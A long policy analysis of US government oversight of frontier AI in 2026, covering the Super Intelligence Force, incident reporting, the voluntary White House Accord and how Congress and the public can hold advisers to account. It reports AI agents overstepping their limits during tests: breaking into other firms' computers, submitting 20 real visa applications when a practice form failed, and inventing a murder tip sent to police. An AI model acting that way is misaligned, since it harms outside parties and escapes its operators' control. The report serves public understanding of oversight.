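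Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mainly from unnamed people briefed on the August meetings, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covered only closed models, which users can reach through the developer but cannot download. The framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. Developers would store a model securely during the review and log who had access to it. A group of officials would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

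*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement. Developers who were not invited could not read the rules that might later apply to them. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House beforehand to ask how it evaluated models and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic's.

The framework would probably not have prevented the July break-ins. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, but the agents broke in during the companies' own tests. An export licence would not have helped much either, since a model can attack another company's computers without being sent abroad.

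The Justice Department's power to prosecute computer crime was more relevant, at least in principle. The June order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. But the main federal computer crime law punishes intentional or knowing conduct by a person or company, so prosecutors would struggle to apply it to a break-in that no human at the developer had ordered or expected.

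The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from companies and sue them. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the incident cannot have prompted it. By then the president and several technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety controls.

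### Who coordinated and who could compel?

| Body | Part in coordinating | Power to compel a developer | Use of that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Director | Met companies in April and August; consulted under the June order | None | None to use |
| Treasury | Called in the banks; shares the lead on frontier models | Sanctions law, which fits AI models poorly | No known use against a developer |
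| NSA | Decides which models the June order covers | None under that order | None to use |
| Commerce | Consulted under the June order; runs CAISI's tests | Export licences, on doubtful legal grounds when people only use a model | Restricted two Anthropic models from 12 to 30 June |
| Federal Trade Commission | No lead role in the June order | Can demand documents and sue | Opened an inquiry |

Of these bodies, Commerce came closest to taking responsibility for the risk. It had technical staff and a legal power it was willing to use, and its officials had to defend the decision to Congress. But no law required it to act on a dangerous model, and its testing agreements depended on developers' consent. If Amazon had kept quiet, Commerce might not have learned of the jailbreak until much later.

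### Would an agency have done better?

The real trouble was arguably disagreement about policy. Hassett suggested licensing, Sacks and Wiles opposed it, and the president rejected even a voluntary order until his staff reduced the access period. An agency would not have changed his mind about regulation, and after the Supreme Court's FTC decision he could probably have dismissed its head. Congress would also have had to pass a law to create the agency, and its members disagreed about AI too.

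This explains the events of May fairly well. Officials had a draft ready, and the president did not want to sign it. Better coordination between Bessent and Cairncross might have produced the draft sooner, but the president could still have refused to sign it.

It explains the following months less well. Trump settled the main question on 2 June by choosing voluntary testing, but two months later people at the AI companies told CNN that the White House had still not put anyone in charge of dealing with them. Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were each leading part of the work. Administration officials said that AI affected too many areas for one branch of government to handle alone. That is true, but companies could still have had one office to call. The dispute between Bessent and Cairncross was also partly about whose job this was, which a statute could have decided.

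The order to Anthropic is harder to classify. Kessler presented voluntary testing and export controls as parts of one approach, in which the government asks first and compels if necessary. That could be a sensible policy, but the administration had not explained it to developers before 12 June, and the June order gave them no reason to expect it. Under a licensing law, Anthropic could have known in advance what safeguards Fable needed and how to appeal. Such a law would not have guaranteed a better decision about the jailbreak, and its procedures might have delayed that decision.

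The Commerce Department has statutory powers, a large budget and a Senate-confirmed head, yet it acted in secret and on uncertain legal grounds. Giving an existing agency responsibility for frontier AI would therefore not be enough unless Congress also gave it a power designed for the job.

Bessent, one of the coordinating officials, apparently came to favour a new body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reported that he proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers under federal supervision. Companies would have had a large say in safety reviews, which critics might reasonably see as too large. He made the proposal partly because developers had complained that reviews were improvised, so he seems to have thought that the existing structure was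 part of the problem.

A czar might have settled the quarrel between Bessent and Cairncross if the president had backed the decision. But keeping Sacks in the job might not have sped up the response to Mythos, since he reportedly helped delay the executive order even after he left. And a czar who wanted to stop Fable would still have needed Lutnick to sign the letter.

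## What can the Super Intelligence Force do?

In October 2026 President Trump assigned four senior officials to coordinate the government's work on AI and called the group the Super Intelligence Force. It can study risks, bring agencies and companies together, and recommend new rules to the president, but it can't order a developer to do anything. Some of its leaders hold legal power in their other jobs, above all the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. None of the four runs the Commerce Department, which tests new models for the government and forced Anthropic to withdraw two in June.

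### How the Force is set up

Trump announced the Force on 4 October in a post on Truth Social, his social media platform. Congress had no part in creating it. Two executive orders he had signed on 29 September dealt with other matters. One told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the other gave a government services website a chatbot, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

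Jay Clayton chairs the Force and remains director of national intelligence, a post he took up on 3 August. He was chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, in Trump's first term, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). He has three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer
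- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, and a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz

The Force's four leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump mentioned no staff or budget in his post, which Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduced. All four have demanding full-time jobs, so the Force presumably relies on people from their agencies.

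Within 120 days, the Force has to send the president a report on these questions:

- What risks and opportunities does AI bring?
- What part should the federal government play in overseeing it?
- How do agencies learn about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures?
- How could the government respond better, including with powers it already has?

Clayton also said the Force would review current law and consider what Congress might do, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

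Accounts differ on when the 120 days began. MeriTalk linked them to the announcement on 4 October, which would make the report due on 1 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counted them from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which would move the date to 12 February. The Force itself may last only 120 days. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* relayed a White House account of the first meeting in which officials described the group as established for that period.

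### Powers that come with other jobs

Ferguson has the most useful powers of the four. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A company that advertised outside safety audits but never had one could be violating the Act. The FTC has long used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy promises.

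A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The words "likely to cause" might let the FTC ask a court to stop a dangerous release before anyone got hurt. This would stretch the law, though, and the company would argue that criminals who misuse the model cause the harm.

Ferguson can't use these powers alone or in the Force's name. The commissioners have to vote to bring a case, and a judge then has to hear it. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys. The FTC had begun its inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers before the Force existed, so it didn't need the Force to investigate them.

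Michael can influence what the Pentagon buys, which matters to companies that want to sell to it. The Pentagon used its buying power against Anthropic, which wanted to keep its limits on military use, by labeling the company a "supply chain risk." But two months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was working on guidance to let agencies get around the label. When Anthropic's challenge reached a federal appeals court in May, one judge saw no evidence of malice by the company, though Michael had called it untrustworthy in a memo, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

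Clayton oversees agencies with a lot of technical skill, including the National Security Agency (NSA), but the law limits what they can do inside the United States. The National Security Act denies the CIA any police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work, lets agencies collect information about American citizens and companies only for certain purposes and under procedures that the attorney general approves. Clayton's agencies can warn the president that a foreign government is trying to steal a model, but they can't search an American developer's servers just because its safety test results worry them.

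Kupor can help agencies hire AI specialists, and he has led a White House recruitment programme called Tech Force. His office has no authority over developers.

The four also have to work with officials who disagree about how much oversight is wise. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Curi (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles had quietly encouraged some oversight. David Sacks, the former czar, and Michael were wary of new rules that might slow development or reduce competition. Clayton can try to get these officials to agree, but if he fails, only the president can settle the disagreement.

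### Twenty visa applications

The Force faced its first incident before it had held a formal meeting. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that instead, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked its systems.

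The next day, the Force's leaders told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately, repair any harm and cooperate with the authorities. They called this process "not optional". PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from a conservative news site, pointed out that they had not specified any penalty for a company that failed to report. (PJ Media dated 19 of the applications to August 2025. That was probably a slip, since MeriTalk and Hoefer put all 20 between May and August 2026.)

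If a company ignored the demand, the Force could criticise it in public and ask the FTC, the Pentagon or the Justice Department to find a law or contract that applied. The Force itself could not punish the company. Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests he did not think developers already had a general legal duty to report.

Anthropic did what the Force wanted, but it had reported the visa applications before the demand went out. It also cut off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught this kind of behaviour, according to HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. The Force may have encouraged this, but Anthropic had its own good reasons to come forward, since it had been reviewing records of its tests since July and was about to offer shares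 to investors.

Another case from the same review shows why demanding immediate reports may achieve less than it seems to. In a test on 18 July, a different Anthropic model invented a tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted it through a website. A spam filter caught it before any detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the nine days between discovering the tip and telling the police. To discover it sooner, Anthropic would have had to monitor its tests more closely.

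### Designing a system for reports

The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and set up three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. The White House assigned Michael to develop a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

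The day after the meeting, three agencies with more technical staff (the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to Hoefer, their guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the limits or security measures its operator put in place. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An outsider's attack that tricks the agent into misbehaving does not in itself count as a control incident.

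The guidance also covers near misses. It recommends that developers keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the cause of each incident and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. If several companies followed it, the government could compare their incidents and learn which safeguards keep failing. That would be an improvement on press reports and company blog posts. But the Force can't make developers follow the guidance.

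Even a company that wants to cooperate might hesitate to write an honest report. As Hoefer points out, a document that explains what failed and when engineers knew about it would be valuable to prosecutors and to anyone suing the company. Ferguson's committee is supposed to coordinate law enforcement while Michael's collects the warnings, so developers will want to know whether Michael's committee will pass their reports to Ferguson's. Congress could limit how courts and prosecutors use the reports, but the Force has no power to do so.

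Anthropic has a further reason to worry, because it would be reporting its mistakes to a system designed by the official who had called the company untrustworthy. Michael may well handle the reports fairly. But a voluntary system could make the developer that reports most openly look the most dangerous, while a company that declines to report could avoid both the legal risk and the bad publicity, at least until someone else discovers the incident.

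### Who is studying the risks?

At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a risk study from PCAST, the panel of outside advisers that Sacks co-chairs. Sacks is leading the study. It will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other research that people could use for good or harm
- "model control and accountability"

The executive order behind the council allows it up to 24 members, most of them from outside government. They include Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose companies would have to follow any rules the study led to. This makes the council an odd choice to assess whether developers can be trusted to control their own models. However, both men know the industry far better than most officials do, and a panel without such people might misunderstand how developers work.

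PCAST can ask a company for unpublished test results, but it can't demand them. If the company says no, the council will have to write its study without them.

### The Justice Department's own task force

The Justice Department can do more to a company that refuses to cooperate, provided it suspects a violation of existing law. The department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review, two senior department officials co-chair the task force, and its members include representatives of the FBI and the National Security Division. It is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, but prosecutors get their powers from the law and would have them without either group.

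The memorandum gives the task force six functions, including organising the department's criminal and civil cases on AI, preventing separate offices from conflicting with each other, and advising on enforcement priorities. The task force must also write guidance on how prosecutors should treat unlawful conduct involving AI and judge companies' compliance measures. That guidance could influence developers more than the task force's warnings, because companies usually take notice of what prosecutors expect of them.

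When the task force asks, local prosecutors and other parts of the department should tell it about new AI investigations and notify it before they bring charges or settle. They don't appear to need its approval. National Law Review expects this arrangement to slow some investigations and give companies' lawyers another set of officials to approach.

The memorandum focuses on people who misuse AI, such as foreign spies, criminal groups and fraudsters. A developer whose test model accidentally gets onto a government website is a harder case. Kupor said the Force would rely on existing criminal and civil law, with help from the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC. But legal experts cited in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* cautioned that product liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. Subpoenas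 and charges are no use against a developer that takes risks if prosecutors can't find a crime.

### The White House Accord

The Force is also responsible for carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. Microsoft did not sign, although it had agreed in May to let Commerce test its models. Clayton leads the working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

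The one-page Accord describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also promises to have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

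On 3 December members of the Force met the companies and set dates for these promises. CNA relayed the White House statement, which contained four commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety.
- By the same date, announce a process for internal controls that check whether models behave as intended and stop them from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
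- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By 31 January 2027, "aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance.

Dates make it easier for reporters and members of Congress to see who is late. Before December, a company could claim to be honouring the Accord without having done anything. But a company can hire an auditor by New Year's Eve and still refuse to show it the most worrying results. The promise about board committees is weaker still, because a company only has to aim for a meeting and can miss the date without breaking its word.

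Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, called the Accord "nonbinding". If a company hires nobody, Clayton can complain and the other signatories can disapprove. The government can't fine the company for breaking the Accord or make it hire someone.

The audits may also be weak, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some reason to pick an undemanding one. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argued that the Accord needed rules for auditors too, partly to protect careful firms from cheaper competitors that cut corners. Accountants who audit public companies' finances must follow detailed rules on independence and evidence. Congress or a regulator could write similar rules for AI audits, but the Force can only suggest them.

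Kupor and other officials think securities law gives the Accord more force than its critics admit. According to Curi, they argue that outside audits and direct reports to the board carry serious legal consequences for a company. Once an auditor tells directors about a dangerous flaw, the directors can no longer claim they didn't know. If they then mislead investors about it, the SEC can investigate and shareholders can sue.

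That is a real threat to companies such as Google, Meta and Nvidia, whose shares trade publicly, and to Anthropic, which filed for a share sale in October. But securities law protects investors, who are not the people most at risk from a model that can shut down a water supply. A company might satisfy the law by describing the flaw accurately in its filings, and still release the model. The threat also has little effect if the company never hires the auditor, because its directors would then know about fewer flaws.

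The FTC might be able to act if a company told customers it was keeping the Accord while breaking it. A company could reduce that risk by saying little about the Accord in public.

The Force will have very little experience of the Accord to draw on, whatever date its report is due. The deadline for hiring auditors falls only a month or six weeks before the report, and the board committees may not meet until the day before it. Trump will probably have to decide whether voluntary controls are enough before anyone can tell whether they work.

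### Clayton's case for the Force, and the critics'

Clayton has said that Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat" and is making developers deal with any harm they cause. He told an interviewer that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and he rejected the idea that the company could blame an AI agent for acting on its own. He also said that any wrongdoing by AI would be for the FTC or the Justice Department to handle, so he accepts that the Force does not enforce the law itself.

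His comparison works well for a developer that has broken a law, but less well for a company about to release a dangerous model legally, because a police officer can't arrest people for conduct that Congress hasn't banned.

Clayton's other main argument is about competition with countries such as China. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. He thinks falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, and leading would make the country better able to deal with them. If the most capable models came from a Chinese company, an American regulator could do very little about how that company tested them. American officials would also no longer be able to learn what the newest models could do by asking American companies, which is now the easiest way to find out.

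The incidents the Force has dealt with came from American developers near the front of the race. Anthropic's model filed visa applications even though the company was in first place, and a faster race could leave companies less time to test. Clayton has said that government should stay informed without holding developers back, but he has not explained what it should do when a developer's test results give it a good reason to hold that developer back.

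Kupor made a different argument against legislation, telling Curi that rules based on a "static set of knowledge" could have unintended consequences. He also suggested that the Force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. He is right that a technical threshold written into a statute could be out of date within a year. Congress could avoid that problem by giving an agency the power to stop dangerous releases and to update the technical tests.

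Clayton, who used to run the SEC, expects oversight to develop through discussion, and has pointed to the risk models that financial companies worked out with the Federal Reserve and the SEC. But banks cooperate with supervisors who can demand their records and penalise them. The Force holds similar discussions but has neither power.

Critics of the administration worry about favouritism as well as weakness. Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that its public positions on AI policy could lead government bodies to target it "disproportionately or selectively", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. The risks it listed included investigations, licensing restrictions and visa action against its staff. Such filings routinely list risks that never happen, and this one did not show that the government had taken any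 visa action. But Anthropic had already faced the Pentagon's label and Commerce's export controls that year. A coordinator with no rules to enforce has to rely on whatever pressure is available, and a company under that pressure may find it hard to tell whether officials are worried about its model or annoyed by its politics.

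## Who can hold a White House adviser to account?

A company that suspects officials of punishing it for its politics would find it much easier to get records and sworn testimony from the Commerce Department than from a White House adviser. Congress regularly questions department heads, the public can request their records, and courts can review many of their decisions. Close presidential advisers escape most of this scrutiny, largely because they have no legal power of their own. The four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are easier to hold to account than a czar because each also holds a senior post at an agency.

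### Can Congress make an adviser testify?

Senators can question a nominee before confirming him, and committees usually get him to promise to return when asked. Sacks never went through this process. The Senate did confirm Clayton as intelligence chief in July 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), but Trump had not yet announced the Force, so the senators were not choosing the person who would lead on AI.

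Presidents of both parties have claimed that Congress can't force their closest advisers even to appear before it. The Department of Justice's *Testimonial Immunity Before Congress of the Former Counsel to the President* (2019) defends this claim in the case of Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. It argues that Congress can't summon the president, because the two branches are equal, and that an immediate adviser acts as the president's "alter ego". It also argues that committees could otherwise harass advisers to influence what they do, that an adviser facing hostile questions might reveal a confidence by accident, and that one who expected such questions might avoid giving unpopular advice.

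This immunity goes further than executive privilege, which protects particular confidential communications. A witness who claims privilege attends the hearing and declines to answer some questions, but a witness with immunity does not have to attend.

The department distinguished advisers from agency heads partly by their legal power. Agency heads administer federal laws and "can and do testify", while immediate advisers "exercise no statutory authority". A czar who lacks the legal power to stop a dangerous release can therefore cite that lack of power as a reason not to testify at a hearing.

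The argument works best for the kind of aide Roosevelt's advisers described in 1937, who would "issue no orders, make no decisions, emit no public statements". The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Advisers’ Testimony Before Congressional Committees* quotes that description. The description doesn't fit Sacks, who gave interviews and co-hosted a podcast, or the Force's leaders, who publicly told every AI company to report incidents. Asking them about what they said and did in public would expose little private advice.

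Advisers often testify when the president lets them. The Congressional Research Service lists dozens of appearances between 1944 and 2014, many about scandals, and far fewer refusals, including one by Tom Ridge, the homeland security adviser, in 2002. Paul Volcker testified three times about financial reform as chairman of President Obama's outside economic advisory board. His testimony is a useful precedent for inviting Sacks to discuss the risk study he is leading at PCAST, but allowing one appearance doesn't oblige a president to allow another.

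Courts have given little support to the claim that White House advisers are immune from having to testify before Congress. In 2008 a federal district judge rejected it in a case about Harriet Miers, a former White House counsel, and ruled that she had to appear before Congress and claim privilege where it applied. The judge left open whether advisers on national security or foreign policy might have some immunity, and a White House AI adviser would probably claim that exception. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. In July 2026 Judge Patricia Millett wrote in *United States of America v. Peter K. Navarro* (2026) that "no court has ever recognized this privilege". Her appeals court assumed for the purposes of the case that the privilege existed, because Navarro would lose either way.

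### What happens to an adviser who refuses?

In 2022 a House committee sought documents and testimony about the attack on the Capitol from Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser in Trump's first term. The committee's lawyer asked whether he would accept a subpoena by email. Three minutes later, before seeing the subpoena, Navarro replied that he was claiming executive privilege. He produced no documents and did not appear to testify. A jury convicted him of contempt of Congress, and he served four months in prison.

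The trial judge held that only the president, or someone authorised to speak for him, can claim executive privilege, and that the president must give the matter some personal thought and take some positive step to claim it. Navarro couldn't show that Trump had done this. Baker McKenzie's *United States court reinforces duty to respond to congressional subpoenas* (2026) explains that the appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that a mistaken belief about privilege was no excuse. According to KIRO 7, Navarro had acknowledged that even a genuine claim would not have excused his complete failure to comply. The Washington Examiner's *Appeals court denies Peter Navarro bid to rehear contempt challenge* reported that the full appeals court declined to rehear the case. His only remaining appeal is to the Supreme Court.

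The case is a weaker warning to advisers than it looks, because it depended on a change of president. When the House or Senate votes to hold someone in contempt, it refers the case to a federal prosecutor, who works for the Justice Department. President Biden had declined to claim privilege for Navarro, and Biden's Justice Department prosecuted him. Trump's Justice Department did not defend the conviction on appeal, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court upholds contempt of Congress conviction for Navarro* (2026). The department's 2019 opinion also states that an adviser who stays away on the president's instructions can't be punished. A Trump adviser who ignores a subpoena in 2027 therefore faces little risk of prosecution before January 2029. The next administration could still prosecute, unless it accepted the 2019 opinion or Trump had issued a pardon.

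A committee can sue instead, but it may not get an answer in time. The House subpoenaed McGahn in April 2019 and later sued to enforce the subpoena. An appeals panel ruled that the House had no right to sue, but the full court set that decision aside. The two sides settled before the full court ruled on the question, according to Inside Political Law's *New lawsuit raises unresolved questions about House civil subpoena enforcement* (2026). McGahn gave a closed-door interview in June 2021, more than two years after the subpoena. Co-Equal's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* lists five House suits to enforce subpoenas against executive officials. A district court upheld the House's right to sue in the first two, but no appeals court has resolved the question.

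A statute lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas, but not against federal officials who refuse on the government's behalf. The House has no such statute. In September 2026 Leon Black, a financier whom a House committee had subpoenaed, asked a court to rule that the committee can't sue him. The court may dismiss his case without deciding that question, because the Constitution protects much of what committees do from lawsuits.

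A committee can get information about the Force more easily, because all four of the Force's leaders hold posts that require Senate confirmation. The committee can call Ferguson as FTC chairman or Michael as a Pentagon official, and the Justice Department's argument for immunity gives them little reason to refuse to testify about those jobs. They could still decline to repeat what they told Trump. Privilege covers advice to the president, but a strong enough need for the information can overcome it. Ferguson would have to say whether the FTC had opened a case, but he might refuse to say whether he had urged Trump to support one.

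### Whose records can the public request?

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), two citizens wanted a report on the supersonic passenger plane the Nixon administration supported. The Office of Science and Technology, OSTP's predecessor, argued that the report belonged to the president. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a White House office counts as an agency if it has "substantial independent authority in the exercise of specific functions". The science office qualified because it evaluated federal research programmes as well as advising the president.

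In 1974, Congress extended the Freedom of Information Act to cover the Executive Office of the President. According to the accompanying committee report, this did not include the president's immediate staff or units whose only function is to advise and assist him, and the Supreme Court has followed that reading.

OSTP took over the work of evaluating federal research. When Judges Sentelle and Srinivasan considered *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016), nobody disputed that OSTP was an agency. The institute, a free-market think tank, had asked for work emails that OSTP's director kept in an account at a private research centre, and OSTP refused to search the account. Sentelle compared this to the director leaving paper files at his daughter's house and claiming that she controlled them. The court sent the case back without deciding whether OSTP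 had to release any particular email.

Agencies can withhold classified material, trade secrets and much of their internal discussion. In a separate case, also called *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Office of Science and Technology Policy*, a district judge told OSTP to release some of the material it had withheld and let it keep the rest private.

The National Security Council's records are much harder to get. In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996), the appeals court held that the council was not an agency, although it has an organised staff and had answered information requests for years. The majority thought the council worked too closely with the president and had no substantial authority apart from his. The public can't request these records, or those of a czar in the White House Office, until five years after the president leaves office. For Trump's second term,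 that means January 2034, and he can keep some kinds of records closed for longer.

*Meyer v. Bush* (1993) is the closest precedent for the Force. It concerned a deregulation task force that President Reagan had set up, chaired by Vice President Bush and including several Cabinet members. The judges considered how closely the group worked with the president, what authority he had given it and whether it had its own structure. They decided, with one dissent, that it was not an agency.

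The Force has a similar make-up, but someone seeking its records could point out that its role goes beyond advising Trump. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that he told it to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. The Force's "not optional" demand for incident reports also sounds like an order.

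The litigation over the Department of Government Efficiency suggests that this might not be enough. In March 2025 a district judge found that the department was probably an agency because it appeared to be directing large cuts across the government. In June the Supreme Court limited the evidence that the watchdog group suing the department could demand. It said that a body's ability to persuade others does not make it an agency, but did not decide whether the department was one. If other courts follow the Supreme Court's reasoning, the Force can best protect its records by insisting that it has no power over anyone.

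A requester could also try the FTC, the Pentagon and the other agencies where the Force's leaders work. Those agencies have to search their own files, but the White House might argue that it still controls any Force documents in those files.

### Are the advisers' meetings open?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to panels that advise the government and include outsiders. These panels must generally announce their meetings, let the public attend and release their papers. Groups made up wholly of permanent federal officials are exempt.

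In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), doctors challenged President Clinton's health care task force, which Hillary Clinton led and which met in private. They argued that the first lady was an outsider because she held no government job. The appeals court treated her as an official for this purpose, so the task force was exempt from open-meeting rules. The court sent the case back to the trial court for more facts about a larger working group that included outside consultants.

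The Force can also meet in private because its known members are all full-time officials. PCAST can't rely on that exemption because most of its members come from outside government. PCAST's risk study may therefore be the most open part of the Force's work, although PCAST can close meetings that deal with secrets and let small working groups prepare drafts in private. If Trump added a czar who worked part-time, as Sacks did, to the Force, its exemption would be harder to defend.

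### What can a court review?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people harmed by an agency's final decision can ask a court to set it aside if it is unlawful or arbitrary. Massachusetts tried this after the 1990 census, when it lost a House seat partly because of how the government had counted federal employees overseas. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the Act, because Congress had not clearly included him. The Court also held that the commerce secretary's census report was not a final decision, because the president could still have changed the figures.

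Officials who carry out a president's decision have less protection from the courts. In 1996 the appeals court in Washington struck down the labour secretary's rules against federal contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, even though President Clinton had ordered the policy.

A judge has little to set aside when an adviser only makes a recommendation or a telephone call. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, the company agreed, so it had no order to challenge. A company can argue that officials unconstitutionally coerced it, but it needs good evidence. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a case about White House pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that the pressure caused their injuries.

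Commerce's June letter to Anthropic was a formal order, but the company would have struggled to challenge it too. The export control statute exempts such decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic would have had to show that Commerce had gone beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. If Congress wants developers to have an easier appeal against an AI regulator, it has to write one into the law.

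### Inspectors general and auditors

An inspector general investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Commerce, the Pentagon, the FTC, the Office of Personnel Management and the intelligence agencies have inspectors general, but OSTP, the National Security Council staff and the White House Office do not. The FTC's inspector general could investigate how Ferguson used the commission's staff for the Force, but no inspector general covers the Force as a whole.

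Inspectors general also depend on the president's tolerance. Trump dismissed about 17 of them on one evening in January 2025. A judge later found that he broke the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general.

GAO, Congress's auditor, can examine most federal programmes, but it has trouble when the White House refuses to cooperate. In 2002 it sued Vice President Cheney for records of his energy task force, and a district judge ruled that it lacked standing. GAO also had to finish its 2025 review of AI requirements without meeting OSTP or the budget office.

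### Cutting off a czar's pay

Congress can also refuse to fund a post. Obama's use of czars had angered many Republicans, and in April 2011 a spending law banned federal funding for four positions, which covered health reform, climate change, the car industry and urban affairs. Obama signed the law but argued in a written statement that the ban would interfere with his constitutional power to supervise the executive branch and get advice. He said he would interpret it so that it did not. Several of the czars had already moved to other jobs, so the ban changed little and no court had to rule on the dispute.

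The Force might also run into an older restriction. An agency that has existed for more than a year can't spend money unless Congress has specifically provided for it, under a rule that the Congressional Research Service traces to 1944. The Force would be a year old in October 2027, if it lasts that long. The White House would presumably reply that the Force is not an agency and that its members' own agencies pay them.

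Scholars disagree about whether czars are constitutional. *The President's Czars* (2012), by Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell, argues that czars undermine both Congress and the Constitution. The book defines czars more narrowly than the press does, counting only unconfirmed officials who make final decisions. Aaron Saiger, who wrote about Obama's domestic policy czars in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2011, was more willing to accept them as White House staff.

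Sacks influenced chip exports but had no power to approve them, so he was probably only an adviser under the Appointments Clause, though much depends on what counts as a decision. Someone more concerned with practical power might reasonably object that the Senate never got to question him, despite how much he influenced the policy.

### One question for five offices

Suppose that in early 2027 an AI agent breaks into a hospital chain's computers during a test, and a newspaper reports that federal officials had known about the model's weaknesses for months. A patient, the chain and the chair of a House committee each ask what the government knew.

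| Office | Patient | Hospital company | Committee chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP | Can request records and sue; OSTP may withhold secrets and internal advice | Same rights as the patient | Can summon the director, who may refuse to reveal advice to the president |
| National Security Council staff | No right to records before January 2034 | Same; officials may choose to brief it | Can subpoena the national security adviser, who would probably claim immunity |
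| Czar in the White House Office | No right to the czar's files before January 2034; agencies may hold copies of some emails | Same | Can issue a subpoena, but enforcing it could take years |
| Super Intelligence Force | Probably no right to its records; can try its leaders' agencies | Same | Can summon all four leaders in their other jobs |
| Commerce Department | Can request records and sue; developers' trade secrets may stay closed | Same; can also challenge some decisions that harm it | Can summon the secretary and ask the inspector general to investigate |

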